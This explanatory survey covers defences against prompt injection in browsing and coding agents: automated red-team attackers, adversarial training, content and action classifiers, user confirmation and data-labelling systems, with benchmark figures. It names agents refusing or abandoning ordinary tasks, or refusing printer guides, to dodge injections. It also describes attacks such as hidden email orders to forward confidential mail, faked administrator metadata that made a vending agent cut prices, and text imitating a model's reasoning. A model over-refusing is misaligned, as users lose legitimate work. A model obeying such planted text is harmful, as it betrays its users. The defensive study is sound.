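The attacker earns its reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender's reward requires it to both resist the attack and complete the original task, so stopping when it sees an injection isn't enough. OpenAI uses this setup to try to keep the model helpful while making it harder to fool. For some image attacks, OpenAI also requires the attacker to preserve the facts that the defender needs. Otherwise the attacker could make the user's task impossible, and training would penalise the defender for a failure it couldn't avoid.

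In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to examine each one. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks developed against one of nine models didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to that model.

Early in training, the attacker used simple commands to disregard earlier instructions. Later, it learned to write text that imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender acted on that reasoning as if it were its own. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently discovered this kind of attack, which fits their account of role confusion.

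OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished its own training. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it releases so that outsiders can't use GPT-Red's skills. For at least one part of GPT-5.6's training, OpenAI used the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to production models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company scaled up the same approach for Astra.

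GPT-Red also worked against a product it hadn't trained on. OpenAI gave it a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order, among other things. It fabricated metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

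Few other organisations could repeat this, because training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several turns. This is a significant gap for browsing agents, many of which receive pages mainly as screenshots.

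### Anthropic's training and its human testers

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. It exposes Claude to injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for identifying malicious instructions and refusing to follow them, even when they look authoritative or urgent. The resignation email would be an example of such an instruction. In its short public description, Anthropic doesn't say whether the model must also finish the user's task to earn the reward, so this part of its training is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

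Anthropic put more emphasis on people when it described this work in November 2025. It said human security researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at discovering creative attacks. It also said its internal red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, continuously tested its browser agent. Anthropic also takes part in competitions where outsiders attack models from several developers.

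OpenAI has since reported different results. In December 2025 it said that its automated attacker had found strategies that appeared in neither its human testing nor outside reports. In July 2026 it said that GPT-Red had broken GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, against 13% for human attackers. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better in general, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it never tries. The competition didn't test that ability because its scenarios were fixed in advance. Anthropic's claim about creativity could therefore still be right, although an automated attacker can produce far more attacks for training than a team of people can.

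### Training attacker and defender together

Academic groups have tried the same idea with much smaller models. CoDeL, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, alternates between searching for attacks that still work and training the model on them. They tested it on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using benchmarks in which the agent calls tools and reads text, so the results don't directly measure how well it protects browsing agents.

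CoDeL's attacker searches a tree of choices. It picks the point in the task where the injection appears, then a method, and then the wording, which another language model writes. Yang and colleagues wanted the search to favour attacks like their 48 rewrites, in which the agent works normally for a while before going wrong. They therefore measure latency, which is the number of steps between the injection becoming readable and the agent's first departure from the user's task, divided by the total number of steps in the run. If an injection becomes readable at step 3 of a ten-step run and the agent departs from the task at step 7, the latency is 0.4.

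The search ranks each branch of the tree by its success rate multiplied by its average latency, plus a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. An attack that works immediately adds almost nothing to its branch's rank, however often it succeeds.

The defender gets separate scores for safety and progress at each step. Refusing the attack scores +2 and obeying it −8, while advancing the user's task scores +1.2 and wasting the step −2.5. A step that refuses the attack therefore totals 3.2 if it also advances the task and −0.5 if it doesn't. A small additional penalty discourages badly formatted actions. CoDeL rescales each score separately before combining them, so that the large safety penalty doesn't outweigh progress. By default, a quarter of the training prompts contain no attack, so the defender also practices ordinary tasks.

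Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When Yang and colleagues froze the defender, the rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the search was finding better attacks. When they instead froze the attacks at AgentDojo's original set, the rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, leaving the defender little to learn in later rounds. Training on fixed attacks looked faster but produced a weaker defender. In the main AgentDojo test, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 4.2% for the full method and 36.4% for the untrained model. In two suites that adapt to the defence, 8.1% and 12.4% of attacks succeeded against the full method.

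Hashmi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter form-filling agent in a simulated web, where another model predicts how each page will look after a click or an injection. A third model writes new tasks, targeting a success rate of about half. The attacker earns a reward only for what the researchers call a success flip. To detect one, the software replays a successful run up to a chosen step, adds the injection and checks whether the agent now fails. The attacker therefore gets no credit for mistakes the agent would probably have made anyway.

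After training, the agent's task completion rate rose from 74.9% to 81.3% without attacks, and from 48.1% to 57.5% against the attackers used in its training. Against Kimi-K3, a much stronger model not used in training, it rose from 23.0% to 30.7%. The attackers only had to stop the agent from finishing, so a failure doesn't always mean that it obeyed a malicious instruction. Hashmi and colleagues also didn't check whether any injections made the task impossible. They tested the agent in a real browser as well, but only without attacks.

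### What the training misses

A developer can train a model on thousands of successful attacks and still cover only a few techniques. A study by He and colleagues used two automated attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports 7,132 working attacks from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unseen attacks. In the worst case, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the injected instructions in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

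Those rates come from only 40 tasks, so they amount to 19 failures against 11. The researchers also chose tasks on which simple attacks already worked, so both rates are higher than they would be on a typical set. Still, the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

He and colleagues blame this partly on repetition. Once an attacker model finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can keep collecting rewards by rewording it. Both tools try to encourage variety, which they measure by differences in the text, but RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker model could pass this check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

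PIPETTE instead breaks successful attacks into recurring components and gives the attacker extra reward when the known components can't explain a new success. After this training, attackers that could revise their injections over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. The researchers haven't yet compared their automatic measure of variety with human judgement.

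OpenAI's use of many defenders also addresses the same problem. Wallace and colleagues support their claim that the attacks are diverse with the test on nine models and their own reading of the attacks. An outsider can't determine from either how many distinct techniques GPT-5.6 trained on.

The training also protects only the model that received it, so developers have to train each new model against attacks, as OpenAI has done with each recent release. The same method may not work equally well on another model. SecOPD, a method published in 2026, trains a model on contaminated input to match what a teacher model would do with clean input. After Yang and colleagues applied it, 4.6% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 14.4% against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, even though the Llama model had been much harder to attack before the training.

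### The cost to usefulness

An agent can avoid an injection by abandoning the task, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that training has worked as intended. Yang and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack, and how many it completed under attack without obeying the injection. The table gives their AgentDojo results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed safely under attack |
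|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 63.2% | 43.2% |
| SecOPD | 4.6% | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Meta SecAlign | 6.8% | 45.6% | 60.2% |
| CoDeL | 4.2% | 77.9% | 83.1% |

SecOPD stopped almost as many attacks as CoDeL, but its agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the untrained model. On Llama, the completion rate fell even further, from 72.7% to 10.3%. Meta SecAlign let through fewer attacks than CoDeL on Llama (2.5% versus 5.1%) but also completed far fewer ordinary tasks (45.6% versus 81.9%). On another benchmark, however, the Qwen model completed slightly more ordinary tasks with Meta SecAlign than without it.

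CoDeL's developers ran all these comparisons and had an interest in their own method doing well. Their defender had also trained on AgentDojo tasks, so some of its gain on ordinary work may come from practice at that kind of task. A test of CoDeL without the progress score is better evidence of what caused the gains, because it compares two versions of the same method. Without that score, the share of tasks completed safely under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%, and attacks succeeded more often.

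He et al. trace the problem to rewards that give a whole run a single score. If the agent obeys an injection at step 12, the score doesn't show which of its words or actions led to the failure, and the agent may learn that stopping early is safer. PIPETTE assigns credit to individual tokens and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. Help Net Security reports that the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before hardening. The loss of usefulness therefore seems to depend on how developers design the training, at least for small models on these benchmarks.

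OpenAI says that training its production models with GPT-Red left all normal capabilities unaffected and that it checked for excessive refusals with tasks designed for the purpose. Its July post gives no figures for this. The Astra system card compares how often models refuse harmless requests, but it mostly covers sensitive topics and requests that are easy to misread as harmful. An agent could do well on that comparison and still refuse to follow the printer guide on a manufacturer's website. An average over ordinary tasks could also hide such refusals if only a few of the tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds on a page.

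## Filtering what the agent reads and limiting what it does

No known training makes a model ignore every injection, so developers also inspect what the agent reads, check what it is about to do and restrict the sites and accounts it can reach. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, which inspects what the company's coding agent reads and checks its actions before they run. Anthropic released it in March and has since extended it to its Chrome extension. Most of the published detail is about the coding agent, whose risky actions are mainly commands and file changes, so the figures apply only loosely to browsing.

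### Scanning incoming content

In the vendor email example, the first safeguard against the hidden order to forward confidential emails is a probe that scans the email before it enters the agent's context, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Google's agent in Chrome has a similar classifier that checks every page the agent sees while the planning model works on its next step.

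Because injections are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent reads 1,000,000 pages, 10 of which carry injections, and its detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pages. It will raise about 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its flags will be real attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would still leave about ten false alarms for each true one. At the false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the detector would raise at least 190,000 false alarms.

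The same detector's flags are correct much more often where attacks are common. If one page in a hundred carried an injection, about 91% of the flags would be correct. A flag on an email to someone whom attackers are known to target therefore deserves more attention than a flag on a random web page.

### What happens after a flag

If an agent stopped at every flag, the user in the million-page example would face about a hundred pointless interruptions for each real attack. Auto mode's probe instead passes the flagged content to the agent with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. The agent can still read the vendor's email and draft a reply. False alarms therefore disrupt the task very little, but the warning protects the user from a real attack only if the model follows it.

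Chrome's classifier has more control over the agent. According to Parker, it blocks actions based on content it classifies as a deliberate attempt to turn the model against the user's goal. Parker concedes that it can't flag everything that might maliciously influence the model.

### Checking actions before they run

If the probe misses the white text, or the model ignores the warning, the agent will try to forward the confidential emails. In auto mode, a classifier then judges the action before it runs. In Claude Code, this classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's other text. The planted text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a compromised agent can't argue that the user would want the emails forwarded. The classifier only has to recognize that a request for draft replies doesn't cover sending confidential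 emails to a stranger.

Google designed Chrome's User Alignment Critic on the same principle. The critic is a separate model that receives information about each proposed action but no unfiltered web content, and it vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and can try a different plan, or return control to the user if it keeps failing.

Hiding the content from the classifier makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent addresses a reply to an unfamiliar person, a classifier that can't read the email can't check whether the address came from the sender's signature or from a planted instruction. Anthropic accepts this limitation in its coding agent. In the Chrome extension, however, the automatic check can see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. This probably helps it interpret clicks, which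 mean little without the page, but it also exposes the check to text on the page.

Anthropic splits the action classifier into two stages to limit false alarms. A quick stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the quick one flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees, the quick stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the full process missed a larger share of dangerous actions. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it rose from 6.6% to 17%.

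Even at a 0.4% false-positive rate, an agent will have one harmless action blocked, on average, for every 250 checked. After a block, Claude therefore receives the reason and looks for a safer approach instead of stopping. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Broad requests, like the one the restructuring email exploited, make this mistake more likely. OpenAI advises Atlas users to avoid prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" and to give the agent specific, limited tasks.

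Outsiders have also tested auto mode's classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Later that month, Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time, Willison reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

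### Whether two layers fail together

In its Opus 5 system card, Anthropic writes that the probes and the action classifier work on different data "so that the two layers fail independently". Suppose each layer misses 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 5% of that 5%, or 0.25% of all attacks, get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 5% get through and the second layer adds nothing.

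In general, the share that gets through is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(probe misses) × *P*(classifier misses, given that the probe missed).

If the classifier misses half of the attacks that get past the probe, the result is 2.5%, ten times the figure for independent layers.

Giving the layers different inputs prevents some shared failures. White text worded to get past the probe won't make forwarding confidential emails look more legitimate. But the restructuring email could pass both layers because its text and the action it requests both look like ordinary business. An attacker who can revise an attack will tend to end up with one like this, since an attack succeeds only if both layers miss it.

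### Asking the user

Browsers can also require the user to confirm some actions. Atlas is designed to ask before making purchases or sending emails. Chrome asks before the agent opens some sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones, and before it signs in with a saved password. The check for sensitive sites uses a fixed list, so an injection can't stop Chrome from asking. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", because a model may have to recognise that the next step is consequential.

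Claude's Chrome extension lets users choose how often it asks for approval. In manual mode, the agent proposes a plan listing the sites it will use, and the user approves it before work begins. The agent must ask again before it departs from the plan, downloads a file or enters sensitive information. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also describes an automatic mode, in which the software checks each action and asks only when needed, and a mode that skips both approvals and automatic checks.

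Confirmation protects people only if they read what they approve. Anthropic tested this by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

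In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But when Claude asks them to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. People may pay more attention when they have a real decision to make, which is a reason to ask for confirmation only for actions that matter.

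The test may understate how well people would protect themselves in a browser, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and a request to send money to a stranger is easier to understand than a line of code. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In an update dated 22 October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for several subscription plans the following week.

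The study also shows that two layers can miss the same commands. By Anthropic's counts, testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). If the failures had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. In this test, a user who reviewed everything auto mode allowed would have added less protection than the two separate catch rates suggest.

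OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra with and without such a check measure unintended outcomes, not injection attacks. The developer site Tenten reports that on an internal test of computer use, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with Astra. With OpenAI's Auto-Review switched on, the rates were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. In Astra's system card, OpenAI treats injection separately from harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions and data loss. A check that catches a model's own mistakes may also catch some attacks, but these figures don't show how many.

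### Restricting sites and accounts

Restricting which sites or accounts an agent can use can still protect the user when an injection gets past the model, the classifiers and the user. Anthropic blocks its Chrome extension from adult sites and known sources of pirated content, and the agent asks before it opens financial sites. Administrators can limit the extension to approved sites. Anthropic also suggests using a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

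Anthropic also restricts the agent's actions. Whatever permissions the user has granted, the extension's agent may not make purchases, permanently delete messages or complete "instructions from emails or web content". Taken literally, the last rule would stop the agent from following the printer guide, so the model presumably has to judge which instructions the rule covers.

Google designed Chrome to limit the agent to the sites a task needs. For each task, the browser keeps one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. The agent could read ingredients on a recipe site and fill a basket on a supermarket's site, but it couldn't open an unrelated site without approval from a gating function that never receives web content. An advertisement embedded from an unrelated origin also wouldn't reach the model. To prevent the model from leaking data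 through the web addresses it writes, ordinary code restricts them to known, public addresses.

Google's first release was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how people used it. The underlying danger extends to other browsing agents. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports that if an injection succeeds, the preconditions for stealing data across origins also exist in Claude for Chrome and Comet.

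Site limits do little against the vendor email, because the attack arrives and does its damage on the same site. The agent needs permission to read and write there to draft the replies. Logged-out mode in Atlas blocks this attack because an agent that isn't signed in can't open the inbox, but that also stops it from doing the user's task. As a compromise, OpenAI lets the user sign the agent in only to particular sites for a task.

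An injection can still mislead a logged-out agent into recommending the wrong product or entering details from the user's request into a form the attacker controls. Logged-out browsing therefore suits research on public pages better than tasks that involve personal information.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control is meant to let an agent use private accounts while limiting what a stranger's text can make it do there. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to browsing agents. Most of the team works at Microsoft, and their system builds on CaMeL, from Google DeepMind.

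CaMeL combines information-flow control with a two-model design that Willison described in 2023. A privileged model plans and acts but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that can't act. The privileged model refers to untrusted values through variables without seeing their contents. Ordinary code tracks what is in each variable and controls where it may go. Google's critic also draws on this work, but Chrome's planning model still reads the page, and the critic is itself a model that can misjudge an action.

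Earlier systems of this kind relied on each tool having one known effect, such as sending an email, and returning labeled results. In a browser, the same click command may follow a link or delete an account. A single shop page may contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the customer's saved card number, so the agent's software can't determine which parts to trust from the site alone.

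SPIDES therefore relies on website operators to label the parts of their pages as trusted or untrusted and to specify which sites may read them. The shop would mark the review as untrusted and the card number as readable only by the user and the shop. Users keep a list of sites whose operators they trust to label content correctly. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

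The agent's context also has a label, which starts as trusted and public. Suppose the context has trust level *I*′ and permitted readers *R*′, and part of a page has trust level *I* and permitted readers *R*. SPIDES hides that part behind a variable if

(*I*′ = trusted and *I* = untrusted) or *R*′ ⊈ *R*.

It hides untrusted text while the context is still trusted, and it hides private data if the context's current label would expose the data to someone who shouldn't see it. On the shop page, the agent at first sees the product and price, with variables in place of the review and card number.

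The agent can send a variable to a quarantined model, for example to summarise the review, but the result comes back as another variable. If the agent needs to read a variable's content itself, it can reveal that content, and the context takes on the content's restrictions. For example, revealing the review makes the context untrusted, and revealing the card number limits the context's readers to the user and the shop. Labels can only become stricter during a task.

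SPIDES then applies two tests to the agent's actions. An action passes the trust test if neither the context nor the action's inputs contain anything untrusted. It passes the reader test if the site receiving the data is allowed to read everything in the context and the inputs. The table shows which tests apply to which actions.

| Action | When SPIDES allows it without asking the user |
|---|---|
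| Reading the page | Always |
| Typing without submitting, or selecting an option | If it passes either test |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on a site not on the user's list | If it passes either test |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on a listed site | Only if it passes the trust test |
| Running arbitrary code in the browser | Never, because SPIDES blocks it |

The rules are stricter on listed sites because SPIDES treats them as the only sites where the user has accounts. A click on such a site could place an order or send a message from the user's account. If a click fails the trust test, SPIDES asks the user.

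Suppose the mail provider in the vendor email example labels messages from strangers as untrusted. The agent at first sees a variable instead of the vendor's message. It could ask the quarantined model whether the message is a meeting request, but it would have to reveal the answer to act on it. Once the agent reveals either the message or the answer, it can't click on the mail site without the user's approval. Even if the hidden instructions completely control the agent, it can't forward the confidential emails unless the user approves. The user also has to approve the clicks needed to draft harmless replies.

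### How SPIDES performed on MicroNet

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, to test this design. MicroNet includes 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to make the agent take a harmful action, and the other half are meant to leak private data.

The test assumes a worst case, which the researchers call a Byzantine adversary. Whenever the main model received planted instructions, the test software replaced its next actions with the attacker's. The resulting rates therefore measure how much a defence can protect the user after the model has failed, not how often the models would fall for these attacks.

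No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models tested. SOPGuard, Wang and colleagues' defence, asks the user before data moves between origins, and 53.2–73.2% of attacks succeeded against it. Another defence, UCM, which hides untrusted content, let through 4.6–6.8%. It stopped every planted instruction but was vulnerable to attacks that supplied false data for the agent to rely on. The benchmark, MicroNet, has only six attacks of that kind, so it provides much less evidence about them.

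Controlling how data moves between sites doesn't stop attacks that stay within one site. In one such attack, a direct message on a social network contains an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard never requested approval because the data stayed on the same site, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES would let a compromised agent type the address into the profile, but not click to save the change.

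Restrictions on movement between sites can also interrupt safe tasks. When the agent had to find a product on a deal website and look it up on a shopping search engine, SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs. SPIDES asked in only four, and never just because the product's name had moved from one site to the other.

The drop in completed tasks varied by model. The table combines the researchers' separate results for tasks that depended on hidden data and tasks that didn't, weighted by the number of tasks in each group.

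| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% |

SPIDES reduced task completion by about 5 to 11 percentage points for three of the models. Opus 5.5 did better with it, partly because SPIDES hid some of the passwords and phishing messages that had led Anthropic's safety classifiers to block some of the model's responses. The gain therefore isn't evidence that the rules helped the model reason. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of running a task, from $0.17–0.66 to $0.37–1.42, depending on the model.

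These completion rates assume that the user approves every request during ordinary tasks. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task under its normal settings, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. In the attack tests, the researchers assumed a user who always tells harmful requests from harmless ones. For attacks using false data, another model, given information about the attack, determined whether the planted data had influenced an action. A real user looking at a request to click a button wouldn't have that help, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

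### What the rules exclude and what remains

If the labels are correct and the user refuses harmful requests, SPIDES prevents planted text from making the agent take consequential actions on listed sites or send private data to unauthorised ones. This protection doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, so an attacker gains nothing by using a phrase that no classifier has seen. However, it doesn't ensure that what the agent reports is true, so a planted review can still distort a summary.

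Some leaks within a single site also remain possible because SPIDES can't distinguish every recipient there. It also assumes that typing has no serious effect until someone submits the text. On a site that publishes text as the user types, the recovery address could become public before SPIDES could block the click that saves it. An agent that hasn't read anything untrusted may send private data to any site without approval, so the rules don't prevent leaks caused by the agent's own mistakes. The researchers tested only agents that read a text representation of the page, not those that work from screenshots.

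The need for labels is a greater obstacle. The researchers built MicroNet with correct labels, whereas operators of real sites would have to add them and keep them accurate as pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this work to providing accessibility information, which many websites already do. On a site that the user has listed as trusted, SPIDES treats unlabelled content as trusted and public. If the user lists a mail site without labels, the vendor's email counts as trusted. If the user leaves the site off the list, the email is untrusted but the confidential messages still count as public, so SPIDES would let the agent forward them.

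## Developers' own tests from one release to the next

Until websites carry labels like those SPIDES needs, users of browsing agents must rely mainly on trained models and on safeguards that sometimes miss an attack. Developers test both before a release, and some publish the results. Anthropic has published the most about browsing, in blog posts and in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. But it has replaced its browser test more than once, so rates from different tests aren't directly comparable.

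### Claude for Chrome in 2025

When Anthropic began a limited trial of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported results on 123 test cases. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% of the time with them.

By November, Anthropic was using a different test. An automated attacker called "Best-of-N" tried and combined many injection techniques already known to work, making 100 attempts in each web environment. The success rates count only attacks that the model encountered, and each is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

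| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The safeguards from the original trial did little against this attacker, cutting its success rate by about a fifth for Sonnet 4 and a twentieth for Opus 4.5. The new safeguards cut it by at least 80% for every model. Moving to a newer model helped in one case but not in another. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than Sonnet 4.

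Sonnet 4's 13.8% is well below the 23.6% from August, but the attacks had changed, so the difference doesn't measure an improvement.

### The harder test of 2026

Anthropic kept updating the test as its models learned to resist the attacks in it. By May 2026, attacks in the existing version almost never worked against the new Claude Opus 4.8, so the company worked with professional red-teamers to build a harder version.

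The red-teamers worked in more complex web environments and adapted their attacks to an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic selected 129 environments that the tested models hadn't seen in training, then ran the attacks on each model, with ten attempts per environment. The injections reached the model through screenshots or the page's text. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked.

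The table gives per-attempt success rates for models that reasoned before acting, which Anthropic calls "thinking". A dash marks a combination that doesn't appear in the system cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in the May card | Newer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 1.16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | – |
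| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | – | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | – | 0% |

Anthropic has published two attack success rates for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. The 0.5% that VentureBeat reported comes from the May card. The June card for Sonnet 5 gives Opus 4.8 a rate of 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts, in the same 129 environments with updated safeguards. The July card for Opus 5 repeats that rate and calls the safeguards auto mode. The model itself hadn't changed, and its rate without safeguards was 31.5% in all three cards, so the lower figure reflects better filtering.

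### Why 31.5% is not a rise from 8.0%

In a single system card, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored close to zero on the older browser test and 31.5% on the new one. A change of test alone can therefore account for a difference as large as the fourfold rise in headline attack rates between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, so that rise doesn't show that the agents became easier to attack.

Anthropic also ran two versions of the test on Mythos Preview, a model it at first gave only to selected users. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of the model's system card, an attack succeeded in one of 148 cases (0.68%) on the earlier version when the model had no safeguards. On the May version, attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts, and at least one worked in 14.0% of the environments.

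The two tests also measure somewhat different things. In 2025 the attacker was a program that recombined known techniques, and the success rate counts the many combinations that failed. People wrote the 2026 attacks and revised them against a real model, and Anthropic then selected high-quality ones for the test. We'd expect a larger share of those to work even if the models had improved.

A lower rate can also be mistaken for progress when the test has changed. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported results for 110 browser environments instead of 129. Without safeguards, Opus 5's rate fell from 3.70% in July to 2.09%, and Sonnet 5's fell from 0.93% to 0.28%, though neither model was new. The description of the test doesn't explain why there were fewer environments, and some settings had changed too.

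### How much came from the models and how much from filtering

Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. In the November 2025 test, replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 reduced the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0% without safeguards. Keeping Sonnet 4 and adding the new filtering safeguards reduced it more, to 2.0%.

By mid-2026, upgrading the model sometimes reduced the rate about as much as adding the newer safeguards. On the 129 environments, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 reduced the rate from 50.7% to 0.93% with no safeguards, while keeping Sonnet 4.6 and adding the newer safeguards reduced it to 1.16%. In the Opus line, moving from 4.8 to 5 reduced the rate from 31.5% to 3.70%, but adding the newer safeguards to 4.8 reduced it to 0.08%.

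About 383 prompt injection attempts against Mythos 5 (29.7%) succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with them. VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of whether the rate with or without safeguards applies to their own set-up.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of Anthropic's training against injections. The difference between two models includes everything that changed between them, and Anthropic doesn't publish results for the same model with and without that training. The browser results also don't show how much auto mode's probes and its action classifier each contributed, or how often the safeguards interrupted harmless tasks.

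### Coding and computer use

Anthropic runs similar tests on coding agents and on agents that operate a desktop through its graphical interface, which Anthropic calls computer use. The attacks come from Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human attackers, and it gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios.

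VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in the February 2026 coding test, even without safeguards. By May, the standard version of Shade couldn't find attacks that worked against Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. With 200 attempts per scenario, this version succeeded at least once in 60% of the scenarios against Opus 4.7, a newer model than those it had trained on. A weak attacker was probably a major reason that no attacks succeeded in February.

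The table gives per-attempt rates with thinking enabled, from the May, June and July cards. Sonnet 4.6's coding rates are inflated because the attacker had trained against that model.

| Model | Coding | Coding with probes | Computer use | Computer use with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 2.99% | 12.0% | 6.21% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.43% | 0.32% |
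| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 0.43% | 0.46% | 0.61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% |

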